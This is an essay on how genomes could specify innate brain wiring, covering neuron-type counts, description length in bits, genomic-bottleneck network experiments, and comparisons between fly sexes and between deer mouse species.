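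If L carries a protein whose binding partner is on E but not on F, the rule can be "connect wherever the two proteins bind". But if E and F carry the same molecules, then m(E) = m(F), and therefore

P(L → E) = P(L → F)

for any function f. No rule based on these molecules can connect L to one centre and not the other.

| Groups with identical molecules | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Escape and feeding centres | The detector connects to both or to neither. A shadow makes the animal eat as well as flee, or has no effect. |
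| Detector and feeding centre | The feeding centre also connects to the escape centre, so hunger can trigger an escape. |
| Detector and escape centre | Axons from the eye reach both, so a harmless shadow can trigger an escape without passing through the detector. |

A hundred identical detectors can share a type if they all need the same partners, so the argument doesn't require a separate type for every neuron. It assumes that only surface molecules affect wiring, an assumption that is too strict for a real brain.

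### Other ways to specify a connection

An axon can connect only to neurons that it reaches. In the example, the escape and feeding centres could carry identical molecules if the detector's axons never came near the feeding centre. Similarly, the fly's smell circuit needs fewer labels because each receptor axon searches for a partner mainly along one path. Lyu and colleagues used this when they redirected their second type of receptor neuron. For two of the three new partners, they also reduced a molecule that affects the axon's route, so more axons touched the right cells. Because the route depended partly on that molecule, position did not remove the need for genetic instructions.

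Position can also alter the neuron's own gene expression. In the worm *C. elegans*, transcription factors specific to a region of the body act together with others specific to a neuron type to produce different motor neuron subtypes at different places along the nerve cord (*PBX-dependent and independent Hox programs establish and maintain motor neuron terminal Identity*, 2025).

Gradients pose a harder problem for the claim that separate connections need separate types. Dombrovski and colleagues found that LPLC2 neurons that respond to the upper visual field make more Dpr13 than those that respond to the lower field, and form more synapses with the giant fibre. Gene expression changed continuously across the population, with no gap that would divide it into subtypes. The gradient affects behaviour. Flies normally make more fast takeoffs when an object approaches from above. When the researchers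 raised Dpr13 in all the neurons, levels rose by 193 percent in the lower group but only 39 percent in the upper one, and the flies then made fast takeoffs about equally often whatever the height of the object.

A second gradient, in a protein called Beat-VI, controls the signals that LPLC2 neurons receive. Neurons covering the upper visual field have more Beat-VI and respond to both upward and downward movement, while those covering the lower field respond little to downward movement. Reducing Beat-VI made the upper-field neurons respond more like the lower-field ones. Neurons of a single type can therefore have inherited differences in both their inputs and their outputs, which a count of types would miss.

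The mechanism is not fully clear. Flies without Dpr13 kept the normal overlap between LPLC2 neurons and the giant fibre, probably because four related proteins can also bind DIP-ε. Their takeoffs no longer depended on the object's height, mainly because they made more fast takeoffs towards the lower end of the range of heights. The researchers could not explain this increase, but they suggest that relative levels of Dpr13 may matter more than the absolute amount.

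Gradients can set the direction of a reaction as well as its strength. *Synaptic gradients transform object location to action* (2023) describes a type of fly neuron that responds to looming objects and connects to two other neurons, which promote takeoffs in opposite directions. Cells covering one part of the visual field connect more strongly to the first neuron, and cells covering another part to the second. This one type can therefore send the fly either way, depending on where the threat is. The same kind of gradient appeared in all 20 of the main types that carry visual signals to the fly's central brain.

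Vertebrates also use gradients. Graded surface molecules help axons from the eye form an orderly map in the midbrain. In the mouse embryo, *Transcriptional network orchestrating regional patterning of cortical progenitors* (2021) found about 70 transcription factors in gradients across the developing cortex, and only six with sharp boundaries. Cortical areas may therefore have some inherited differences that don't show up in a count of neuron types. This weakens the contrast between a deep brain specified in detail and a uniform cortex, although it does not show how much the gradients specify.

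The order in which neurons are born can also affect wiring without leaving a lasting difference between them, since early axons may find partners before later ones arrive. Molecular labels can be temporary too, as they seem to be in the fly's T4 and T5 cells, so a circuit may need distinct neuron types only while it forms.

Spontaneous activity is another source of order. Before a newborn mouse's eyes open, waves of activity cross its retina. Neighbouring cells fire together, which helps their axons strengthen connections with the same targets and sharpens the map in the superior colliculus. This refinement doesn't require a separate label for each cell in the map. Activity is much less suited to determining how the animal responds to a shadow, because it can distinguish an escape centre from a feeding centre only if the two already differ in position, inputs or molecules.

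The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger objects more broadly to treating the genome as a description of the finished circuit. In Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, he argues that nobody can predict the circuit from the genome's short instructions without letting the brain grow. On this view, surface molecules still matter, but their effects depend on what has already grown around them. The same protein could contribute to different connections at different times, so the genome does not need a separate instruction for each pair of neuron types.

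Therefore, not every inherited connection requires distinct neuron types. They are hardest to do without when axons meet several possible partners in the same place and must connect to the right ones before the animal has had any relevant experience. This is probably common in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where neurons are closely mixed and control reactions that have to work early in life.

### Differences that don't affect wiring

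Neurons can also belong to different types for reasons unrelated to their connections. They might detect different hormones, use energy differently, release different peptides or fire in different patterns. In the hypothalamus, for example, the two groups of appetite-suppressing neurons have different hormone receptors but similar targets. Chen and Macosko argue that each innate behaviour needs specialised neurons because it has its own inputs, outputs and dynamics. Inputs and outputs depend on wiring, but dynamics can depend on the channels and receptors inside a circuit. If they are right, new types can evolve because a behaviour needs different dynamics as well as different wiring, which makes a count of types a less direct measure of inherited wiring.

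Wiring and other properties often change together because the same transcription factors control both, but they can also change separately. When Özel and colleagues reduced one transcription factor in Tm1 neurons, 73 percent of the neurons sent their axons to the layer where Tm2 axons normally end, while the rest of their shape stayed the same.

Even a difference in surface proteins may not determine how a neuron connects. Lyu and colleagues report that dozens of these proteins differ between types of smell receptor neuron, yet changing two to five of them redirected most of the axons. Some of the others may serve as backups, act at a different stage of growth or play no part in matching neurons to their partners.

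There is less evidence from mammals. Medical Xpress' *Genes give neurons a 'GPS' to form the brain's neural circuits* (2026) reports that a machine-learning analysis of mouse brain data found a genetic "wiring map" that guides neurons to the correct regions. But neurons in an escape circuit also have to connect to the right cells within those regions. Marblestone and Payne write in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that no scientist has a wiring diagram of the reward circuits in a mammal's brain. Without one, researchers can't tell how many of the clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem differ in their connections.

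A wiring diagram would also show how many types work together in each circuit. In *C. elegans*, 15 interconnected neurons form a reflex circuit that responds to harmful stimuli. *Pervasive homeobox gene function in the male-specific nervous system of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2025) describes a single transcription factor, UNC-42, that helps set the identity of all 15. UNC-42 acts with other factors, so the neurons can share a circuit and still belong to different types. Several types may therefore serve one reaction, as several serve thirst.

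## From a number of types to a number of bits

An atlas gives the number of neuron types, but to measure how much an animal inherits, we need to measure the instructions that build them. The usual unit for instructions is the bit, the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among four such options takes two bits, and choosing among n takes log₂ n bits. The description length of a structure is the number of bits in the shortest instructions that would produce it. A chessboard pattern with a million squares has a very short description ("alternate black and white"), but the results of a million coin tosses almost never have one much shorter than the full list.

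Description length also depends on what carries out the instructions. A bread recipe can be short because it doesn't have to explain how yeast works. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, argue that the genome is similarly incomplete, because it only guides an embryo whose cells organise themselves through physics and chemistry. The number of bits in DNA therefore measures only what the genome contributes to a brain.

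### How much the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four chemical bases, so it holds at most two bits. The ceiling for the whole genome is

3.1 billion × 2 = 6.2 billion bits,

or about 775 megabytes. In his interview with Marblestone, Patel gave the size as 3 gigabytes, a figure that people often quote. It counts a full byte (eight bits) for each letter, as an ordinary text file does, and is about four times too high.

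Natural selection has shaped only a small part of this DNA. A letter that can change without affecting survival or reproduction is largely an accident of history and carries little or no instruction. Harmful variants tend to stay rare, so Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, used the DNA of living people to estimate how many letters matter. They concluded that mutations are harmful in about 7 to 9 percent of the noncoding genome, which makes up the great majority of our DNA and includes the switches that control genes but doesn't specify proteins. That is roughly 220 to 280 million letters, and the DNA that specifies proteins adds a little over 20 million. At two bits each, these letters would hold about 480 to 600 million bits, or 60 to 75 megabytes.

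Comparisons between species give a slightly higher total. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, describes an analysis of 240 placental mammals, which found that selection has constrained at least 332 million letters of human DNA, enough to hold 664 million bits, or 83 megabytes. The evidence for particular letters is weaker than the evidence for the total. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, from the same project, identifies only about 101 million of them individually. The two approaches also identify partly different letters. In Di and colleagues' analysis, the 5 percent of sites that have changed least among primates contained only about 17 percent of the harmful mutations.

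A letter holds two bits only if selection almost completely determines which letter it is. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information by how far selection narrows the outcomes that evolution would otherwise produce by chance. If selection fixes n letters, they hold 2n bits, but weak selection only makes some letters more likely than others at each site. In one of their simulations, a trait depended on 1,000 sites with two options each, which could have held 1,000 bits. Weak selection maintained 88 bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per site. Di and colleagues found that 79 to 85 percent of harmful noncoding mutations are only weakly harmful, so the true human total could be well below 480 million bits. The weakly selected sites should still be counted, because many slight biases can add up to a large change in a trait.

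Nobody has established how much of this DNA is for the brain, let alone for the hypothalamus and brainstem. When Patel asked how many letters of DNA the steering subsystem takes up, Marblestone said he didn't know. He pointed out that much of the genome serves needs that humans share with yeast, such as obtaining energy and recycling waste. He suggested finding the genes that distinguish the steering subsystem's neuron types and guide their wiring, then measuring how much DNA those genes occupy. The result would be hard to interpret, because neurons elsewhere reuse many of these genes.

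Whether tens of megabytes is a lot depends on what the DNA has to describe. In their work on the genomic bottleneck, Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a full wiring table for *C. elegans* would take about 90,000 bits, well within the 200 million its genome can hold. For the human cortex, even listing only the existing connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times what the human genome can hold.

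But there are far fewer neuron types than neurons. A table showing which of the 5,205 neuronal clusters in Yao and colleagues' atlas connect to which would have 5,205² entries. At one bit per entry, it would take about 27 million bits, or 3.4 megabytes, which fits in a mammal's genome. The genomic bottleneck therefore rules out an inherited list of connections between individual neurons, but not one between types.

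### A worked example with 1,024 types

Suppose an animal has K = 1,024 neuron types and its genome has to specify only which types connect to which. The number of bits needed depends on how the genome encodes those connections.

The most direct way is a table with a row for each type that sends signals and a column for each type that receives them. Each box needs one bit, for yes or no, so the table costs

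K² = 1,048,576 bits.

If each type connects to only 20 others, most of the boxes say no, and naming the 20 targets is shorter. C(K, 20) is the number of ways to choose 20 types from K. Each choice takes about 139 bits, so the full list costs

K × log₂ C(K, 20) ≈ 142,000 bits.

Real neurons find their partners partly through the molecules on their surfaces. Suppose that there are 20 such molecules, that each type either has or lacks each one, and that the molecules alone decide which types connect. The genome then has to specify which molecules each type carries and which pairs of molecules produce a connection:

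K × 20 + 20 × 20 = 20,880 bits.

Even the list of molecules for each type may be unnecessary. Ten genes that are either on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, enough to give every type its own. Suppose that three of the ten genes control each surface molecule. Choosing the three takes log₂ C(10, 3), or 6.9 bits. Three on/off genes have eight combinations, and the genome needs one bit for each to specify whether the molecule appears. The cost falls to

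20 × (log₂ C(10, 3) + 8) + 20 × 20 ≈ 700 bits.

The embryo also has to switch on the ten genes in the right cells. If each gene depended on three of ten earlier signals in the same way, this would add about 150 bits.

The table compares these costs, leaving out the extra 150 bits, with the costs for four times as many types, for which the gene code needs 12 genes instead of 10.

| What the genome specifies | Bits for 1,024 types | Bits for 4,096 types |
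|---|---|---|
| Every box in the wiring table | 1,050,000 | 16,800,000 |
| 20 targets for each type | 142,000 | 733,000 |
| 20 surface molecules and their pairings | 20,880 | 82,320 |
| A code of on/off genes that controls the molecules | 700 | 720 |

The same 1,024 types can thus require anywhere from 700 bits to more than a million, a range of about 1,500-fold. The number of types sets an upper limit on the information in the inherited wiring, provided that the genome specifies only whether types connect. It sets no useful lower limit, because about the only firm requirement is that something distinguish the types, and ten on/off genes can do that.

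Comparisons between brain regions have the same problem. Yao and colleagues' families for the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain 3,875 clusters, while their family of excitatory neurons from the cortex and neighbouring regions contains 517. The deep regions would need 56 times as many bits as the excitatory family if each group had its own full wiring table, but less than 3 percent more with the code of on/off genes.

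Real animals probably fall between these extremes. Özel and colleagues sorted fly neurons into 174 clusters, each with about ten lasting transcription factors from a pool of 95. Specifying one cluster's combination takes 43 bits, so listing all 174 combinations would take about 7,500 bits. Numbering the clusters would take about 1,300. But the fly may not need either list, since where and when each neuron was born could determine most of the combinations.

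### Why compressibility has to be measured

The 700-bit code is cheap because it can produce very few of the possible wiring tables. A table with n boxes can take 2ⁿ forms. There are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 descriptions shorter than n − c bits, and each can produce only one table. The share of tables that can be shortened by more than c bits is therefore less than

2ⁿ⁻ᶜ / 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᶜ.

For c = 20, that is fewer than one table in a million. Almost every possible table for 1,024 types would need nearly all of its 1,048,576 bits.

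Because evolution doesn't pick tables at random, it may have settled on circuits that follow short rules, but some useful connections may not fit any rule. The genome could correct a single connection with 20 bits, which is exactly enough to identify one box in a table of 1,048,576. Adding 1,000 such exceptions to a 700-bit code would bring the total to about 20,700 bits. The important unknown is how many connections in the deep brain are exceptions, which can't be determined from the number of types.

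Researchers can study this by compressing real wiring diagrams. *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023) compares the number of bits needed to list each connection separately with the number needed by a description that uses repeated patterns, such as small groups of neurons wired in the same way. One diagram, from the learning centre of a fly larva, has 198 neurons and 6,499 connections, which would take about 25,000 bits to list separately. The diagrams came from several species and stages of development, and all of them could be described in fewer bits than a separate list would take.

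*Generative models of the human connectome* (2015) replaces the wiring diagram with a rule and a few parameters. The resulting networks resemble the human brain's large-scale connections in their overall properties, which is a much looser standard than reproducing each connection. For example, a rule might give the right number of long connections and still link a threat detector to the feeding circuit.

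All such results are upper limits, since no general method can prove that a description is the shortest possible. They also measure the finished wiring, some of which comes from experience or chance. To apply these methods to a mammal's hypothalamus and brainstem, researchers would need a wiring diagram they still lack, preferably one from newborn animals.

### How much information genes carry in a fly embryo

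The worked example treats genes as either on or off, but cells can also respond to how much of a gene's product is present. Bauer, Petkova and colleagues (2020), in *Trading bits in the readout from a genetic network*, measured how much difference this makes in the early fly embryo. Four genes, known as the gap genes, are active in broad bands along the embryo's length. Their proteins provide each cell nucleus with information about its position, which influences which part of the body it will help to form.

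The researchers used measurements from 38 embryos to calculate how much information the expression level of one gap gene, *hunchback*, carries about position. The exact level carries 2.09 bits. A cell that could detect only whether the gene was on or off would get 0.92 bits with the best possible cutoff. Two cutoffs would give it 1.4 bits. To use all the information, a cell would have to distinguish eight or nine levels.

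Together, the levels of the four genes' proteins provide slightly more than four bits of information about position, enough to locate a nucleus to within about 1 percent of the embryo's length. To get all of this information, a cell needs eight or more bits about the four levels, because some of the precision adds nothing about position. Reading each gene separately also loses information. A cell limited to a certain number of bits does best by reading combinations, such as the ratio of one protein to another where their bands overlap.

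If cells could reliably distinguish four levels of each gene, five genes would be enough for the 1,024 types in the worked example, since 4⁵ = 1,024. The number of on/off genes is therefore not a strict minimum either. But distinguishing more levels takes more DNA. Bauer and colleagues cite estimates that a single regulatory element, a stretch of DNA that responds to such proteins, can pass on one to three bits. A cell may need several elements to distinguish the levels of one gene.

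This extra DNA does not have to set every detail precisely. When the team set eight cutoffs at random, more than one set in 1,000 worked about as well as the best. Selection would then have to supply only about log₂ 1,000, or ten bits, to find a good set. That is little more than one bit per cutoff, far less than eight exact values would take. Counting every adjustable feature of a neuron at full precision would overestimate how much information evolution had to supply.

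### Networks built from short instructions

Several groups have tested how far the wiring of an artificial neural network can be compressed before the network stops working. Each connection in such a network has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and the network usually acquires its weights through training. In these experiments, a much smaller set of numbers, standing in for a genome, generates the weights instead, and researchers test the network before it learns anything further.

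Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, based their model on surface molecules. It uses the equation

W = XOXᵀ,

where X records which genes each neuron expresses, O records how the products of those genes interact, and W is the resulting wiring. (Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.) The 20-molecule scheme in the worked example has the same form, with K × 20 entries in X and 20 × 20 in O. Earlier work used the equation with on/off genes to predict wiring rules for the electrical connections between neurons in *C. elegans*. Barabási and colleagues let all three tables contain graded values, so that they could improve X and O by standard training methods.

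The first test used a simple network that recognises handwritten digits and has 7,840 weights. Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy, and ordinary training reached 93 percent. With five genes, the generated network exceeded 80 percent, but X and O together contained half as many numbers as the original weights. Matching the trained network took nine genes and 90 percent as many numbers as the weights. The rule saved so little because the model still had to store a separate list of genes for each neuron.

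The savings were much larger when position determined gene expression. The team laid the neurons out on a grid and gave each gene a centre from which its expression faded with distance. Three numbers described a gene's activity across a whole layer, regardless of how many neurons it had. The simple network passed 80 percent accuracy with less than 2 percent as many numbers as before. A larger network, with about 620,000 weights, passed 80 percent with roughly 155 numbers, about 4,000 times fewer than its weights. The worked example shows a similar drop when a code of ten genes replaces a separate list of molecules for each type.

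The generated version of LeNet-5, a more complex network, was less accurate than the standard version. It got 96.7 percent of digits right, compared with 98.95 percent, with about half as many numbers to store. The model also leaves out much of development, because it begins after neurons have taken on their identities and reached their partners.

Shuvaev and colleagues used a second neural network as the genome. Each neuron in the main network has a binary label whose digits stand for the presence or absence of molecules. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the connection weight between them. The researchers alternated between training the main network on a task and training the genome network to reproduce the main network's weights. The table shows how well the generated networks performed before any further learning.

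| Task | Compression | Performance at the start | Performance after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | about 3,500-fold | Almost as good as after full training | — |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Close to the fully trained level | — |

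The cheetah's performance fell only modestly at higher compression, so 4.9-fold is not its limit. But how far a network could be compressed without losing much performance varied greatly with the task and could not have been predicted from the network's size. Shuffling the generated weights in the digit network reduced its accuracy to chance, which shows that the genome had stored a particular arrangement and not just a good mixture of strong and weak connections. That arrangement was also specific to its task, since a network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights.

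These ratios compare numbers of parameters rather than bits. The smallest digit genome has 613 parameters, which would take about 20,000 bits to store at 32 bits each. The ratios also leave out the information in the neurons' labels, which Shuvaev and colleagues assume development supplies. For neurons that receive an image, the labels already contain the position of each pixel. An animal's genome would have to encode at least some of the process that gives neurons their labels.

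Two studies from 2026 extend the idea to networks that grow. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* describes networks of repeated modules that must remember sequences of binary digits. When the researchers trained the connections between modules directly, the number of parameters grew with sequence length and with the square of module size. When they instead trained a small generator to produce those connections, longer sequences required almost no extra parameters. The generated networks also withstood random changes to their connections better, particularly when the modules were small. With either method, however, networks that solved more with fewer parameters tended to be less robust.

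*Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) gives its generator the network's age as well as the positions of its neurons. One compact set of instructions can then produce different wiring at each stage of growth, and the researchers select for good performance at every stage. Similarly, an animal might not need a separate wiring plan for each age.

These experiments show that short instructions can produce useful, specialised networks, but they are weaker evidence about how short an animal's instructions are. Repetition makes compression easier, and the cortex and cerebellum are much more repetitive than the hypothalamus and brainstem. None of the tasks required dozens of separate reactions to hunger, cold, predators and potential mates, and a network that had to produce those reactions might compress less well.

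### Comparing genes with neuron types

Mammals have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the mouse atlases report a few thousand neuron types. On one view, these numbers are consistent. Many genes do jobs unrelated to neuron types, such as building hair follicles or maintaining basic parts of the cell, but evolution can also adjust a single gene in more than one way, since a protein may have several active sites. Allowing for both, a genome might have room for instructions for a few thousand types, each with its own properties.

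The obvious objection to the comparison is that genes work in combinations. Thirty genes that can each be on or off have more than a billion combinations, so 20,000 genes place no practical limit on the number of types. Defenders of the comparison reply that a billion random combinations would not be a billion separate designs, because understanding such a brain would require studying the 30 genes, not each combination.

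Neurons do use something like these random combinations to help tell their own branches from those of their neighbours. Vertebrate neurons make different sets of proteins called protocadherins, and insect neurons make different versions of a protein called Dscam1. Two neurons of the same type can carry different sets, so this variety adds many molecular identities without adding types or separate behaviours.

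Side effects provide a better argument for the comparison. A mutation might help the animal by making Purkinje cells more active, but also disturb the striatum and the auditory cortex. Other mutations can correct the disturbance, but they may have side effects too. Evolution can satisfy all the requirements only if there are enough features it can adjust separately. Thousands of types that each need independent tuning would therefore require thousands of adjustable features, even if a few genes were enough to tell the types apart.

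Critics answer that this limits how easily an animal can evolve a new function, not how many functions an existing genome can support. Proteins often do several jobs, and viruses carry out many functions with very few genes. Even defenders of the comparison might accept that it can't rule out tens of thousands of neuron types. The number has to come from the atlases, and the comparison is at best a rough check on it.

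Both sides have a point, because they are counting different things. Ten genes can distinguish 1,024 types, but the 700-bit code can't set a million connections independently. The number of independent adjustments is closer to what description length measures, and counting genes or types doesn't give that number. Many of these adjustments are probably made outside genes, in the DNA that controls them. Di and colleagues estimate that active enhancers, one kind of this DNA, cover more than 200 million letters, compared with about 30 million where a mutation would alter a protein. Most mutations in enhancers do no harm, but enhancers cover so many letters that they have about as many weakly harmful mutations as protein-coding DNA, or about twice as many, depending on how researchers identify the enhancers.

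### What the count leaves out

The full wiring table gives an upper bound on the bits needed to specify which types connect, but it doesn't include the strengths of those connections. If each of the 1,024 types has 20 targets, there are 20,480 connections. Specifying one of 16 possible strengths for each would take four more bits per connection, or 81,920 more bits in total. A rule could again greatly reduce this number. In the fly's escape circuit, for example, a gradient in one surface protein helps adjust the number of synapses across a population of neurons.

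Connection strengths matter in real nervous systems. *A Functional Preservation Score for Auditing Connectome Operations* (2026) examines the wiring of *C. elegans*, in which a few connections are much stronger than the rest. Rounding all the strengths to a single four-bit scale turned at least 73 percent of them into zeros, because the scale had to extend to the strongest connections. With only three possible values, at least 98 percent became zeros. Using finer scales for some connections reduced these losses to 27 and 32 percent. This also preserved more of the signals to the worm's muscles in one simulation, but not in a second that used a different model of neurons.

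Each type also needs receptors for the hormones and signalling molecules that affect it. If the genome specified separately for every type which of 100 receptors it has, this would add 102,400 bits. Some of these receptors matter a great deal for drives. For example, a neuron without the leptin receptor would need to get information about the body's fat stores from other cells.

A neuron's threshold, the amount of input it needs before it fires, can also differ between types with identical wiring. The threshold might determine whether a mouse flees from a small shadow or only from a large one. Sixteen possible thresholds for each type would add 4,096 bits, or fewer if many of them worked equally well.

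Types can also differ in how their activity and its effects change over time. For example, AgRP neurons continue to affect eating after their activity ends, while thirst neurons do not continue to affect drinking. The two circuits could have the same table of connections but differ in their neurons' ion channels, the chemicals they release or the speed at which their synapses change. The genome would have to specify those differences as well.

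## Whether the number of types changes with behaviour across species

Even if the number of neuron types is a poor measure of bits, it might still rise and fall with the amount of innate behaviour. Comparing species can test this. If evolution builds new innate behaviour mainly by adding neuron types, a species with more innate behaviour should have more types than a close relative with less. If evolution mainly adjusts existing types, the two species should differ in how many neurons belong to each type, which genes those neurons express or what they connect to.

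Two species can behave differently without one having more inherited machinery, which weakens the test. A father that cares for his pups and a father that ignores them may have the same circuits at different settings. The test is most informative when one animal has a whole routine that the other lacks, such as the courtship song of male fruit flies.

### Worms, flies and mice

Researchers have nearly complete counts of neuron types for the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. For the fly, they used electron microscopes to produce connectomes, or complete wiring diagrams. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) sorts the neurons of one female's brain, mapped by the FlyWire project, into types. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) does the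 same for a male's brain and nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord.

| Animal | Neurons | Types | Neurons per type | Main basis for the types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 118 | 2.6 | Anatomy |
| Female fly, brain only | 139,255 | 8,453 | 16 | Shape and connections |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 11,710 | 14 | Shape and connections |
| Mouse, brain only | About 100 million | 5,205 | 19,000 | Gene expression |

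The table lists more neuron types for the fly than for the mouse, but the two counts use different definitions of a type. Schlegel and colleagues define a type as a group of neurons that are each more similar to neurons in another fly's brain than to any other neuron in their own brain. They adopted this definition after finding that about a third of the types proposed from an earlier, partial connectome could not be reliably identified in a second fly. Nobody can apply it to mice yet, because there is no whole-brain connectome of a mouse.

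The fly counts also include much rarer types, because the researchers reconstructed nearly every neuron and could recognise a type with only one neuron on each side of the brain. The mouse atlases sampled a few percent of the brain's cells and needed dozens of similar cells to form a cluster. Sequencing has the same limitation in flies. *Comparative single-cell transcriptomic atlases of drosophilid brains suggest glial evolution* covers three fly species, with 43,689 to 49,830 nuclei from each, or roughly one for every cell in the central part of the brain. A type with two neurons would contribute about two nuclei, too few to form a cluster.

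In the fly's optic lobe, sorting neurons by their connections produced about four times as many types as the 172 found by gene expression. Part of that gap comes from differences in which neurons the counts cover. An earlier version of the male fly study, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* (2025), lists 249 types that lie wholly within the optic lobes and 337 that carry signals from them to the central brain. The ratio between the two kinds of count is not fixed, so multiplying the mouse figure by four would not give a reliable number of types defined by connections.

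The definition of a neuron type used for flies is probably better for judging inherited circuitry, because it includes the type's connections. A type that recurs in different flies with similar connections is likely to be largely inherited.

The worm and the fly are easier to compare, since both counts of types take anatomy into account. The male fly has 552 times as many neurons as the worm and 99 times as many types. Its innate behaviour is much richer, including courtship and flight, but it also has elaborate eyes, six legs, wings and a better memory, all of which need neurons. Comparing such different animals therefore can't isolate the contribution of innate drives to the number of types.

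### Male and female flies

The two sexes of one species share almost all their genes and most of their anatomy, so comparing them involves fewer confounding differences than comparing species. A male fly chases a female, keeps her in front of him and sings by vibrating a wing. A receptive female slows down and opens a plate at the end of her abdomen to let him mate. Flies inherit these basic routines, though experience can modify them.

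In the brain, Berg and colleagues found 8,069 types with the same form in both sexes and 138 with different forms. Another 289 types occurred only in the male and 71 only in the female. The totals are therefore

male: 8,069 + 138 + 289 = 8,496 types

female: 8,069 + 138 + 71 = 8,278 types.

The male has 218 more types than the female, an increase of 2.6 percent. This is the best evidence for the test, because the male is the sex that sings and pursues. But the increase is small, and some of the extra types may have nothing to do with courtship.

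The sex differences are concentrated in the middle of the pathways from the senses to the muscles. In the 2025 version of the study, only 2.5 percent of male-specific neurons lie in the first three processing layers after the senses, compared with 18.5 percent of neurons with the same form in both sexes. Of the 337 types that carry signals out of the optic lobes, only one is specific to males. Males and females therefore have nearly the same neurons for seeing and hearing, but their brains use the information differently.

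Some of that difference would not appear in a count of types. One type of neuron, vpoEN, responds to courtship song and has much the same shape in both sexes. In females it excites the neurons that open the plate to accept a mate. Males lack those neurons, and their vpoEN neurons connect instead to a male-specific type in a group that promotes courtship and aggression. In another type, the male's neurons grow an extra branch that reaches additional partners, and 57 percent of their output goes to neurons that are specific to one sex or differ between the sexes.

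The genetic instructions behind these differences may be fairly compact. Two genes for transcription factors, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, produce different proteins in males and females. Cachero, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2010), in *Sexual Dimorphism in the Fly Brain*, describe evidence that the male form of *fruitless*, acting in about 2,000 neurons, is necessary and sufficient for many parts of courtship. In the male connectome, 89 percent of male-specific neurons in the central brain appeared to express at least one of these genes, compared with 6.4 percent of neurons with the same form in both sexes.

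Many neurons are missing from females because they die during development. One group of related neurons has 349 members in the male and 205 in the female, but 199 and 201 when sex-specific neurons are excluded. A single instruction for cells to die in females could remove many types. The male still needs instructions for wiring the neurons he keeps, so the number of types lost does not measure how much information is needed to specify the difference between the sexes.

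Male and female mice differ much less in their cell types than male and female flies do. About 0.5 percent of the clusters in Yao and colleagues' mouse atlas came mainly or entirely from one sex, whereas 4.2 percent of the fly's types occur in only one sex. Male and female mice still differ in how they mate, fight and care for pups. Either the sexes produce these different behaviours mostly with shared types, or gene expression is too coarse to distinguish the types that differ.

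### Deer mice with different family lives

Two species of North American deer mouse, which diverged about two million years ago, allow a similar comparison in mammals. *Peromyscus polionotus*, the oldfield mouse, is monogamous, and fathers care for the young almost as much as mothers do. *Peromyscus maniculatus* is promiscuous, and in laboratory tests its fathers provide little or no care. These differences are heritable.

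Chen, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice*, sequenced nuclei from the preoptic region and its surroundings in six males and six females from each of two deer mouse species. They sorted 52,121 neurons into 53 clusters. Both species had all 53, so the team found no neuron type that appeared or vanished along with fatherly care. Six clusters seemed to differ in their number of neurons between species or sexes.

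| Neuron type | More numerous in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressin neurons | Promiscuous species | 1.6 |
| Oxytocin neurons | Promiscuous species | 1.6 |
| Counterpart of mouse cluster I-16 | Monogamous species | 1.6 |
| Counterpart of mouse cluster I-26 | Monogamous species | 3.4 |
| Counterpart of mouse cluster I-20 | Males of both species | 1.7 |
| Counterpart of mouse cluster I-18 | Males of both species | 1.5 |

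The screen used a lenient cutoff, so up to three in ten of the differences it found could be false positives. The team then stained brain tissue to check the vasopressin, oxytocin and I-20 neurons, and confirmed a difference in all three.

Vasopressin provides the strongest link to behaviour. Earlier experiments by the same laboratory had shown that extra vasopressin in the brain makes deer mice build poorer nests for their young, and that its gene is about three times as active in the hypothalamus of the promiscuous species. The new data split that difference into two parts. The promiscuous species has 1.6 times as many vasopressin neurons, and each expresses the gene about 1.8 times as strongly:

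1.6 × 1.8 ≈ 2.9.

Evolution therefore seems to have altered a parental behaviour by changing two quantities within an existing type.

The other links between neuron types and behaviour are weaker. Chen, Richardson and colleagues connect the I-16 neurons to parental care, but Moffitt and colleagues found that this cluster was also active during aggression in mice. Oxytocin neurons are more numerous in the promiscuous species, even though they are thought to support pair bonds. They develop from the same precursor cells as vasopressin neurons, so their numbers may have changed as a side effect of a change in vasopressin neurons. The two species also differ in burrowing and in how they regulate body temperature, which the preoptic region helps to control.

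Changes in gene expression were far more widespread than changes in number. In each cluster, between 18 and 3,401 genes differed in activity between the species, and genes for neuropeptide receptors were especially common among them. A neuron with more of a receptor responds more strongly to the matching signal, so these differences could change behaviour without a new neuron type or connection. The same paper cites the example of voles, in which the level of one vasopressin receptor in the pallidum contributes to whether a species forms pair bonds.

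One type, I-20, changed differently in two places. In part of the pallidum, the tissue containing I-20 neurons covered about twice as much area in males as in females in both species. In a small nucleus of the preoptic region, males had more of these neurons than females, but only in the promiscuous species. The two groups look the same in their gene expression, so they count as one type even though they have evolved separately.

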